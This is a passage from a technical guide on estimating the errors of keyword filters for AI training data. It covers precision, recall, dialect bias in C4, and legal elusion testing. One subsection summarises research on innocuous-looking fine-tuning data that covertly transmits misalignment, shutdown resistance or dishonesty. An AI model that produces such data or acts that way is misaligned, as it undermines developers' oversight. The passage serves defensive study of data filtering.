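| poison | 900 | 270 | 630 | 30% |
| All other terms | 2,500 | 1,130 | 1,370 | 45% |
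| Total | 11,700 | 1,800 | 9,900 | 15.4% |

Three common words cause 80% of the false positives. The long tail of rarer terms does most of the useful work.

A random sample of 400 hits would include only about 30 for "poison", too few to judge the term. The developer can instead label 100 hits from each row, but must weight the results by the number of hits in the row. If the reviewers found 5, 5, 4, 30 and 45 unsafe examples, pooling the 500 labels would give a precision of 17.8%. Weighting them would give 15.3%, which is close to the true figure. Even if none of 50 labeled hits for a term is unsafe, its precision could still be as high as 7%.

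Breakdowns by term from real data show similar patterns, though for harmless topics. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) used keywords to find teenagers' online posts about AI. The term "AI" matched 78 of the hand-labelled posts, and nine of those matches were wrong. The next seven terms made one wrong match between them. But "AI" also found 69 relevant posts, more than any other term, so removing it would have ruined the search.

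For the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), researchers searched the prompts in several public fine-tuning datasets for 795 cybersecurity terms. A handful of terms caused a substantial number of false positives, and the researchers excluded 17 from the count used to decide whether a prompt is about cybersecurity. These included "policy", "secure", "sandbox" and abbreviations such as "DOS", which can mean an old operating system or an attack that overloads a website. Excluding a broad word causes the filter to miss few relevant prompts when more specific terms usually appear beside it.

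In the invented dataset, where no other term catches the same examples, removing a term costs more. The developer could also narrow "kill" so that it counts only within ten words of a term for a person or an animal. Suppose the narrower rule keeps 180 of the 210 unsafe hits for "kill" and 600 of the 3,990 safe ones:

| Change to the list | Unsafe flagged | Safe flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
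| None | 1,800 | 9,900 | 90% | 15.4% |
| Remove "kill" | 1,590 | 5,910 | 79.5% | 21.2% |
| Narrow "kill" | 1,770 | 6,510 | 88.5% | 21.4% |
| Remove "kill", "drug" and "shoot" | 1,400 | 2,000 | 70% | 41.2% |

Removing "kill" gives almost the same precision as narrowing it, but misses 180 more unsafe examples. In real data, removing a term prevents fewer false positives and misses fewer unsafe examples than its row in the table shows, because other terms will still flag some of the same examples.

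*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied the rules that security software uses to detect attacks, and found that the exceptions people add to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. Exceptions that narrow a keyword list can also accumulate, so that the filter misses more content over time. For example, an exception for "kill" near "process", added to avoid flagging computing questions, would also exempt a response that describes the process of killing someone. Exceptions need written reasons and regular tests, as the terms themselves do.

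### Errors by topic and source

The same labels can show which kinds of safe text the filter flags most. Suppose 6,000 of the safe examples in the invented dataset are refusals of harmful requests, and the filter flags 4,800 of them. The false positive rate is then 80% for refusals and 2.7% for the other 192,000 safe examples.

To calculate these rates, the developer needs to know how many safe examples each group contains, including those without hits. Counting by source is easy because a fine-tuning dataset usually records where each example came from. For topics, a program can group examples with similar vocabulary, and a person can name the groups. Counting by dialect is much harder because few datasets record it, and software that guesses it can make errors that affect the result.

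### Why precision depends on prevalence

If the invented dataset held 200 unsafe examples instead of 2,000, the same filter would flag 180 unsafe examples and 9,990 safe ones, and its precision would fall from 15.4% to 1.8%. A developer who switches to a cleaner data source may therefore think the keyword list has got worse.

This matters when a developer reads a published precision figure, because test sets usually contain far more unsafe text than real data does. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in large web datasets for pretraining are toxic. One of the test sets used in the paper, a public one from OpenAI, has 522 toxic texts out of 1,680, or 31%.

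Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tested filters for users' prompts on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts. With a hand-picked list of biosafety terms, the filter caught 18 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged two safe ones, for a precision of 90%. With a much longer list, it caught 22 and wrongly flagged 13, for a precision of 63%.

In the invented dataset, 1% of examples are unsafe. At the same rates, the first filter would flag 1,200 unsafe and 13,200 safe examples, for a precision of 8.3%. The second would flag about 1,470 unsafe and 85,800 safe examples, for a precision of 1.7%.

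These converted figures are very uncertain, because the first filter's false positive rate comes from two mistakes on 30 safe prompts. Meng and Zhang's exact method gives an interval of 0.8% to 22% for the true rate. If recall stayed at 60%, precision in the invented dataset could be from about 3% to 42%. When unsafe examples are rare, a useful estimate of the false positive rate requires hundreds or thousands of safe test examples.

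The safe examples also have to include some that are easily mistaken for unsafe ones. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested programs that decide whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. One method made no false matches on random pairs of unrelated companies, but it wrongly matched 4.6% of unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. Similarly, a keyword filter could show no false positives on recipes and grammar exercises but wrongly flag refusals and first-aid advice in the real data.

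Mendu and colleagues found that, besides the toxic pages, 3.4% to 10.6% of web pages discussed harmful subjects without promoting harm, as news reports and health advice do. Suppose 3% of a web dataset is toxic and another 7% is harmless discussion of the same subjects. A keyword filter that flagged exactly this 10% would have a precision of only 30%.

The safest course is to label a sample of hits from the dataset the developer intends to filter. A published recall and false positive rate can give a first estimate of the share of hits that are false positives, but only if the developer knows roughly how common the targeted content is and the safe test examples resemble the safe documents in the dataset.

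### What the word list removed from C4

The best-known study of false positives from a word list is about pretraining data. Dodge and colleagues examined what the Shutterstock list had removed from C4, Google's collection of English web pages. They published three versions of the dataset, so that others could look at the removed text as well:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
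| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. This is expected because a single listed word is enough to discard a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

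The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages to find out what the pages were about. They represented each page by the words most typical of it, then used k-means clustering to sort the pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

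This doesn't mean that 69% of the removals were mistakes. Some groups consisted of hate speech, which the filter was also meant to remove, and a group about a harmless subject can contain offensive pages. The study gives no overall precision for the list because the researchers did not label every page in the sample.

They also looked for 22 patterns of words that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

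PMI = log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))]

A value above zero means that pages with the mention were removed more often than average. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. If they read 50 for each word, the 95% intervals are about 13% to 35% and 24% to 50%, so the difference between the two words may be due to chance.

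Several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. The word "sex" is on the list, and many whole-word matching rules treat a hyphen as the edge of a word, so "same-sex" may well have caused some of these removals. If so, an exception for "same-sex" would have kept those pages in the data.

The most widely quoted result concerns dialect. The researchers used an existing model that estimates how closely a text resembles four varieties of English, and gave each page the most likely label. The word list removed these shares of the pages:

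- African American English: 42%
- Hispanic-aligned English: 32%
- White-aligned English: 6.2%
- Other English: 7.2%

In the finished dataset, 97.8% of pages had the White-aligned label and 0.07% had the African American English label. Together with the removal rates, this implies that about 440,000 pages in African American English reached the word list and about 255,000 got through. The roughly 185,000 that were removed made up under 1% of all the pages the list removed, so a small random sample of removals could easily have missed them.

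The dialect labels have serious limits. The model that assigned them learned from 60 million tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity in the places where people posted them, and a web page can be very different from a tweet. The labels describe a page's language, and the researchers deliberately did not try to identify its author. The results may also be partly circular, because swear words or reclaimed slurs could both make the model more likely to choose African American English and cause the filter to remove the page. The figures are removal rates rather than false positive rates, since nobody checked how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmful.

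A gap between 42% and 6.2% is still large enough to need an explanation. A developer who finds such a gap in a fine-tuning dataset should read hits from both groups before deleting anything. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all when building datasets from web pages.

### Later evidence on whose text filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared several filters on the same pretraining data. They took five samples of about 100,000 web pages each from Common Crawl, found the names of people, and matched them to a database with each person's gender and origin. They divided these people into Western and post-colonial groups, the second of which includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Then they counted how many mentions each filter would remove along with the sentence around them. The results for two word lists and two classifiers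 were:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Part of the gap seems to come from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it was not in the top five for Western women in the full samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier say that removing such text is not necessarily bad but still changes which women appear in the data.

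The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list include "married to" and "of white", which are weak evidence of hatred on their own. For the Shutterstock list, one of the five is "dick". The study covered only sentences that name a person, so many of these matches may be men called Dick. The study has no labels for which sentences are harmful, so it can't show how many of the removals were wrong. It also covers only people well known enough to be in the database.

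*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the 2026 follow-up, did collect human judgments. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, often because it contained practical information or a political opinion. The implied precision of 11.5% can't be generalized to all hits, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and two of the four filters were classifiers. The students also agreed on only 85% of the sentences.

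The study compared groups using only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Among these, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of sentences that mention cisgender people (people whose gender matches their sex at birth). This does not necessarily mean the list would remove 76.8% of all sentences about transgender people.

For mentions of Central America, the figure was 99.3%, while one of the classifiers flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences. A rate so close to 100% could come from many copies of similar pages, or from one listed word that often appears in them. A breakdown by term and website would help find the cause.

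### Stricter lists on the CORD-19 papers

Meng and Zhang also measured how much more text a filter removes as its keyword list grows. They used CORD-19, a collection of scientific papers about coronaviruses, and removed or redacted any record that matched one of three lists. A short list of precise terms removed 0.46% of the records. A list of biosafety terms chosen by people removed 20.87%, and a list that combined all the terms removed 70.40%.

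Without labels for dangerous papers, these removal rates can only set limits on precision and recall. If 1% of the papers contained dangerous information, precision would be at most 1.4% for the longest list and 4.8% for the middle list, even if they caught every dangerous paper. The short list could have perfect precision, but it would catch at most 46% of the dangerous papers.

The choice of dataset probably explains much of the steep rise. A virology term that is rare on the general web appears in a large share of papers about a virus. Drug names would likewise appear in a large share of a fine-tuning dataset for pharmacists. A developer should therefore test a list separately on each specialised source before using the list.

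### When over-removal is acceptable

Many researchers accept false positives to get a clean dataset. *RARE* (2026), which describes a way to build tests for search systems, argues that losing some valid content is better than keeping flawed questions, which would make the test results unreliable. In one step of its method, a language model rejected unsuitable material with a recall of 89.6% and a precision of 57.5%, so more than four in ten rejections were wrong. Accepting that error rate is reasonable if there is plenty of material from which to write new questions.

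The argument is also strong for much pretraining data. C4 still had 156 billion tokens after the word list removed 42 billion, and most of the lost pages had close substitutes. Checking every hit would have cost far more than collecting additional pages.

A simple rule shows when the trade is worthwhile. Deleting a group of hits makes sense if:

precision × cost of keeping an unsafe example > (1 − precision) × cost of losing a safe one

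At a precision of 15.4%, deleting every hit is justified only if keeping an unsafe example does more than 5.5 times as much damage as losing a safe one. At 1.8%, the threshold rises to 55 times. In the invented breakdown by term, it is 19 times for "kill" but only 1.2 times for the rarer terms, so a developer could delete hits for the rarer terms and check the hits for "kill". Even a very high threshold may be acceptable for instructions that could help someone cause mass deaths.

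The defence is weak because the rule depends on the assumption that losing one safe example does as much harm as losing any other. A filter that deleted 5% of the safe data at random would do little damage. But most of a keyword filter's false positives fall in a few subjects and ways of writing, so a dataset can be large overall and still have too little of one kind of text. In C4, for example, pages labelled as African American English were already scarce before the word list removed 42% of them.

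Fine-tuning datasets run short of examples on a topic much sooner. In the cybersecurity report's keyword counts, OpenOrca had 37,451 prompts about cybersecurity among its 4.2 million examples, while Alpaca had only 172 among its 52,002. If a harm filter with words such as "malware" and "exploit" deleted 90% of these prompts, OpenOrca would still have about 3,700, but Alpaca would have about 17.

Suppose 120 examples in the invented dataset explain what to do after an accidental poisoning, and the filter deletes 110 of them. The developer loses 0.055% of the dataset, but 92% of its examples on this topic. The model may still have learned the facts in pretraining, but it now trains on far fewer examples of calm, practical advice to a frightened person. The developer has to test after training whether this changes the model's behaviour.

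Developers can often replace lost examples by having another model write new ones, so over-removal is less of a problem than it was when people wrote most fine-tuning data. But they first have to know what is missing. New first-aid examples will also contain the word "poison", and the same filter will delete them unless the developer changes it. Advice written by doctors or lawyers is also expensive to replace.

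The developer should therefore count the examples on each topic, as well as the total, before and after filtering. If a topic loses more than half of its examples, or falls below a minimum such as 100, a classifier or a person should check the flagged examples on that topic before anyone deletes them. In the poisoning case, a person could check all 110 flagged examples in an afternoon.

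## Estimating what the filter misses

A developer who reads the flagged examples can count the safe ones among them, but learns nothing about the unsafe examples the filter missed. In the invented dataset, the filter catches 1,800 of the 2,000 unsafe examples. The other 200 are among the 188,300 unflagged examples, about one in every 940, and normally go into training without anyone reading them.

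### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

The best-known study of what keyword searches miss is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). They tested IBM's search software STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents that lawyers needed to defend a company in a lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. Paralegals ran the searches and kept revising them until a lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

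Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 requests. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Precision averaged 79%, so most of the documents they retrieved were relevant.

To find the missed documents, the researchers sampled parts of the collection where they expected to find many of them. If a search had required four terms to appear together, they sampled documents that contained only some of them (Blair, 1996, *STAIRS Redux*). They mixed these samples with ordinary search results, and the lawyers judged both without knowing which was which. The researchers did not count relevant documents outside the sampled parts as misses, so true recall may have been lower than 20%.

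Blair attributes the lawyers' mistake to what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance". A search of a large collection nearly always finds something useful, so it is easy to believe that the search missed little. A developer who looks through a few hundred correct hits from a keyword filter can make the same mistake.

The computer scientist Gerard Salton disputed the conclusions in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), arguing that 20% recall was typical for searches with such high precision. In an earlier test of Medlars, a medical search service that relied on human indexers, narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, while broad searches had 89% recall and 20% precision. Salton also pointed out that Blair and Maron had criticised full-text search without comparing it with manual indexing on the same documents.

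Salton's objection matters for training data because a keyword filter usually resembles a broad search. It flags any example that contains at least one of perhaps thousands of terms, whereas the lawyers' searches often required four or five terms to appear together. The 20% figure is therefore a poor forecast of a filter's recall, but a better guide for rules that combine terms. If "lethal" appears in 50% of the unsafe examples on some subject and "dose" in 60%, and the two words occur independently, a rule that requires both will flag only 30% of those examples.

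Neither side's argument supports the lawyers' belief that they had found 75% of the relevant documents. Blair adds that a careless search for missed documents makes recall look higher, because the evaluator finds fewer of them. IBM said its internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90%.

### Why unsafe text gets past a list

A keyword filter can miss text that describes its subject in ordinary words. For example, a recipe filter that looks for "recipe", "cook" and "bake" will miss "Put the potatoes in at 200 degrees and take them out after an hour." Blair and Maron found the same problem in documents about an accident at the centre of the lawsuit. Some writers called the accident an "event" or a "situation", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". A search for "steel quantity" missed documents that counted girders and beams.

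There is some evidence of this gap in pretraining data. Mendu and colleagues used a prompted language model to label a million pages from Common Crawl and another million from C4, which Google had filtered with the Shutterstock list. Mendu and colleagues report these shares of toxic pages:

| Kind of harm | Common Crawl | C4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Self-inflicted | 0.9% | 0.4% |
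| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ideological, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Sexual pages, which the Shutterstock list mainly targets, are much rarer in C4 than in Common Crawl, while pages about illegal activities are almost as common. These results can't be attributed to the list alone, because Google also cleaned C4 in other ways and the samples may differ in age. The labels are also imperfect, since the prompted model found 79% of the toxic pages in a set that experts had labelled.

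A keyword filter can miss euphemisms and new slang. In the documents Blair and Maron searched, people who might have been to blame for the accident tended to call it an "unfortunate situation", and engineers called a burned-out circuit "fried". Blair and Maron also traced one device, the "trap correction", and found it called the "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours because they ran out of time. People who know what a filter looks for can also choose their words to avoid it.

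A keyword filter misses content in languages its list does not cover. An English list that contains "poison" will not match *Gift*, the German word for poison, and adding "gift" to the same list would flag every English example that mentions a birthday gift. The developer needs a separate list for each language and a way to tell which language an example is in, which is difficult when a conversation switches between two.

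A keyword filter can miss harm that lies in the whole conversation. Suppose a quiz assistant must not reveal that the answer is 42. A user guesses 40, 41 and 42, and the assistant replies "No", "No" and "Yes". Each reply is harmless on its own, but together they give away the answer. The filter would miss this even if it searched every turn, because no turn contains a word that belongs on a keyword list.

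Training data can teach a behaviour by example without naming it. A thousand responses might each praise the user's writing without mentioning flattery. Any one of the compliments could be deserved, but a model trained on all of them may learn to praise everything. A reviewer who reads the examples one at a time could reasonably mark each one safe.

### Sampling the unflagged examples

To estimate how many unsafe examples the filter misses, a program picks unflagged examples at random and people label them the same way as the sampled hits. Random sampling also avoids the weakness of testing a list on the documents that inspired it. The *Alignment Pretraining* list reached 100% recall in that kind of test.

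Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the 188,300 unflagged examples and find three that are unsafe:

estimated misses = 3 / 3,000 × 188,300 ≈ 188

estimated recall = 1,800 / (1,800 + 188) ≈ 91%

With only three unsafe examples found in the sample, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is safer than the Wilson interval. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing three or fewer unsafe examples, and its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing three or more. Here the interval runs from about 39 to 550 missed examples, which puts recall between about 77% and 98%.

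Other sample sizes give these results, if the developer knows that the filter caught 1,800 unsafe examples:

| Unflagged examples read | Unsafe found | Estimated misses | 95% interval for misses | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2,300 | 44% to 100% |
| 300 | 1 | 628 | 16 to 3,470 | 34% to 99% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 188 | 39 to 550 | 77% to 98% |
| 30,000 | 32 | 201 | 137 to 284 | 86% to 93% |

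A sample of 300 gives almost no information about recall. It has a 73% chance of containing no unsafe examples. Finding none would offer little reassurance, because it would still happen about one time in five if the filter had missed half of the 2,000 unsafe examples.

At one minute per example, reading 3,000 takes 50 hours and reading 30,000 takes 500. The larger sample may be worth reading if the developer will use the filter for years, but for a single dataset it could take less time to improve the filter.

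The 1,800 is also an estimate. In the earlier sample of 400 hits, 62 were unsafe, which implies between about 1,440 and 2,270 unsafe hits overall. Combining the least favourable ends of both intervals gives a recall of 72%, and the most favourable ends give 98%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of legal search specialists, warns that sampling only the unreviewed documents can overestimate recall and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well.

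### What lawyers have learned about small samples

Lawyers call this kind of check an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of unflagged documents that are relevant. Their experience is useful because they often search for a few relevant documents in a very large collection.

They often choose a sample size from a margin of error. The law firm Sidley says a typical test has a margin of two percentage points and a sample of 1,000 to 2,400 documents. That margin is too wide for the invented dataset, where 2% of the unflagged examples is 3,766, nearly twice the number of unsafe examples in the whole dataset. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* gives an example with a five-point margin. Reviewers find five relevant documents among 383 sampled from 100,000, so the number missed could be from 400 to 3,000.

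A 2023 patent case shows how a low elusion rate can mislead. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Favro had to decide whether a company should search its emails again. After one round of searches, the company sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had left out and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That rate implies about 490 missed documents (95% interval 60 to 1,780), compared with the 54 the company had produced from that round.

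One of the original searches looked for "neck", "fan" and forms of "infringe". A new search that replaced the last term with two people's surnames found 28 more documents, all of which the company judged relevant. Favro also ordered the company to review the results of another search, partly out of concern about how it had carried out the elusion test. A developer who finds a document the filter missed should likewise search the rest of the dataset for similar examples.

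Some lawyers accept a search if a sample of the leftover documents contains nothing relevant. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* shows that good searches often fail this test. To guard against recall below 70% at a prevalence of 1%, the test needs a sample of about 1,200 documents. The filter in the invented dataset has a recall of 90%, but it would fail about 72% of the time because the sample would contain at least one of the 200 documents it missed.

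Dimm also warns that reviewers may start to overlook relevant documents when nearly everything they see is irrelevant. If a sample contains only three unsafe examples and a reviewer overlooks one, the estimate falls from 188 misses to 126. The developer can reduce this risk by mixing flagged examples into the sample without telling reviewers which ones they are.

Dimm instead proposes sampling from the whole dataset and stopping once the result is clear. To test whether recall is above or below 75%, reviewers read random examples until they have found 25 unsafe ones. They accept the filter if it flagged at least 24 of these and reject it if it flagged 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue to 50, 100, 200 and finally 400 unsafe examples, with new limits at each stage. Testing a filter with 90% recall takes about 50 unsafe examples on average, which means reading about 5,000 examples if 1% of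 the dataset is unsafe.

Reading the unflagged examples that look most suspicious is a good way to find new terms for the list, but only a large random sample of the rest can limit how many misses there could be in total. Suppose a classifier's scores put 150 of the 200 misses into a group of 5,000. Reading 1,500 of these should turn up about 45 misses. But if a developer also reads 1,500 of the other 183,300 examples and finds nothing unsafe, there could still be up to 450 misses among them.

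### Data with nothing for a filter to match

Sampling works only if a reviewer can recognise an unsafe example. Two lines of research have produced fine-tuning data that changes a model's behaviour even though the examples look harmless.

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the first, subliminal learning, in 2025. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on these sequences chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues had filtered out any reference to the trait. They also found that a misaligned model could pass on its misalignment through numbers, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

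The filter in these experiments was far stricter than a blocklist. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely followed the original method and kept only outputs made up of three-digit numbers and separators. The preference sometimes got through even though no keyword could have. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise removed every surface reference to the trait before training.

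Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to real fine-tuning data. They used a model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A keyword filter removed words associated with the animal, and another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training a model on the remaining text raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The effects for elephants and wolves were below three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The preference for dolphins rose almost as much when the sentences criticised dolphins.

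Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that in the open models they tested, it depended on LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. It also weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. In one set-up, a trained model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched and 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before training. The researchers could not examine OpenAI's models in the same way because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle.

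The evidence is strongest when both models start from the same base model. Results across different models are mixed, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on its own output has more reason to worry than one who uses text from an unrelated model.

Estimating how much each training example influences the model may identify the responsible ones. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three models. The best one worked well for some combinations of model and animal but poorly for others, and the researchers could not explain why. Removing individual tokens generally worked better than removing whole examples.

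The second line of research used data that reads much more like ordinary fine-tuning examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026) searched for datasets that cause one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. For each behaviour, the researchers excluded 7 to 45 words and phrases. The lists included obvious terms such as "DUI" and, for some behaviours, everyday words such as "car" and "road". The researchers still produced 6,575 datasets that made one of these behaviours more common.

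One of the four methods excluded the listed words only by telling the models writing the data to avoid them, so some of its examples may contain them. Still, twenty-one machine learning researchers who looked at some of the datasets struggled to predict which behaviour each would cause. They guessed correctly 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused more than one behaviour.

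These results don't show how often such data occurs by accident, because the researchers searched for it deliberately. Each dataset had only about 150 examples, the effects were often modest, and some did not recur when the researchers trained the model again. But the paper also cites a case in which a dataset of business skills used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after deployment, to have made the model more dishonest.

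### What a longer list can fix

A developer who knows why the filter missed each example can decide whether to add terms. Suppose the 200 misses in the invented dataset have these causes:

| Cause | Misses | Would a longer list help? |
|---|---:|---|
| Slang, euphemism and unlisted spellings | 80 | Yes, once someone finds the terms |
| Languages not covered | 40 | Yes, with a list for each language |
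| Ordinary words | 60 | Rarely, without many more false positives |
| Harm across a whole conversation | 20 | No |

If new terms caught all 120 examples in the first two rows, recall would rise from 90% to 96%. If they also flagged 4,000 more safe examples, precision would fall from 15.4% to 12.1%. The developer would also have to keep looking for new slang. For one request in the lawsuit, Blair and Maron started with three key terms and later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

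Harmful content written in ordinary words is harder for a keyword list to catch. To catch the potato recipe, a list would need words such as "potatoes" or "degrees", which also appear in farming advice and weather reports. A longer phrase would cause fewer false positives but would probably match only that recipe. A classifier that reads the whole text is more likely to catch such examples, and harm spread across a conversation, but only if the developer also runs it on examples the keyword filter didn't flag.

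The table omits behaviour taught by example because no single example in such a dataset has to meet the definition of unsafe. A longer keyword list or a larger sample would not reliably find it. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The developer can also test the new model after training, including on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mentions.

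## Checking keyword hits with a classifier

A keyword filter flags "How do I kill a zombie child process?" because it contains the word "kill". A classifier scores the whole question and can classify it as a question about computers. A two-stage filter searches every example for keywords, then runs the classifier on only the hits to determine which are unsafe.

Suppose that in the invented dataset, the classifier confirms 95% of the unsafe hits and 10% of the safe ones:

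| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword hits | 1,800 | 9,900 | 11,700 |
| Hits the classifier confirms | 1,710 | 990 | 2,700 |
| Hits the classifier releases | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Precision rises from 15.4% to 63.3%. If the developer deletes every confirmed hit, the dataset loses 0.6 safe examples for each unsafe one, compared with 5.5 for the keyword filter alone. But recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the classifier releases 90 unsafe examples on top of the 200 that the keyword filter missed. Even a perfect classifier would leave recall at 90%, because it checks only the keyword hits.

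The rates for the whole filter are simple products:

overall recall = keyword recall × share of unsafe hits confirmed = 90% × 95% = 85.5%

overall false positive rate = keyword false positive rate × share of safe hits confirmed = 5% × 10% = 0.5%

The classifier's two percentages have to be measured on labelled hits. Published error rates usually come from broader test sets, and safe hits are harder to judge than ordinary safe text because they share words with unsafe text. An average can also hide a higher error rate on one kind of text. Of the 9,900 safe hits, 4,800 are refusals of harmful requests. If the classifier wrongly confirms 15% of these and about 5% of the other safe hits, the average is still about 10%, but the developer loses 720 refusals. A classifier that reads only the prompt would do far worse on refusals because it would see the harmful request but not the refusal.

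Because the classifier removes most false positives, the developer can afford a longer keyword list. The three lists that an earlier section compared would give these results with the same classifier:

| Lowest term score allowed | Hits to check | Confirmed hits | Overall recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 3,380 | 1,528 | 66.5% | 87.0% |
| 0.7 | 11,700 | 2,700 | 85.5% | 63.3% |
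| 0.5 | 31,600 | 4,775 | 90.3% | 37.8% |

The longest list had a precision of only 6% on its own. With the classifier, it has the best recall of the three, and more than a third of the confirmed hits are unsafe. The real precision might be higher, because a longer list mostly adds safe examples that have little to do with harm, which a classifier should easily reject.

A developer can train a classifier on labelled examples or use an existing one. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that accepts text or images. The model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. Developers can use the scores to set stricter thresholds for some categories than for others. OpenAI defined the categories, so the developer still has to check them against the written definition of "unsafe".

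### A two-stage filter on 410 million documents

*Deep Ignorance* describes a two-stage filter in unusual detail, though for pretraining data. Researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted to train models that had never learned facts relevant to biological weapons. As a proxy, they used fairly harmless biology that someone would need to know before attempting anything dangerous.

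The 6,178-term keyword list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. One sentence in the paper implies that a document had to contain more than two listed terms to be flagged, but according to an appendix and most other passages, two were enough. The 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance* has the same inconsistency.

The classifier was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them harmful. Nearly all the documents with expert labels were scientific papers, which are very different from most web pages. To add variety, the researchers used one model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another, Llama 3.3 70B, to label about 75,000 web documents. The classifier processed long documents in pieces, and the whole document was flagged if any piece scored above the threshold.

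The researchers tested the keyword list on two sets of labelled documents:

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without web documents | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| With web documents | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The web documents all came from text that the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The 98% recall therefore applies only to scientific papers and their rewritten versions, and does not account for harmful web pages that use none of the listed terms.

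The precision figures are also too favourable, because the published rates imply that 36% of the documents in the broader test set were harmful, a far higher share than on the web. Llama's labels are probably a better guide. Llama labelled only about 11% of the flagged web documents as harmful, so nearly nine in ten hits may have been wrong.

The classifier's effect depended heavily on its threshold. At 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about one keyword hit in nine. This is close to the 11% from Llama, as expected, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels. For most of their experiments, the researchers used a much lower threshold of 0.0105, which removed any keyword hit that scored above about 1%. In the midtraining data, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96% at the low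 threshold and 2.02% at 0.5.

### What the filters did to the trained models

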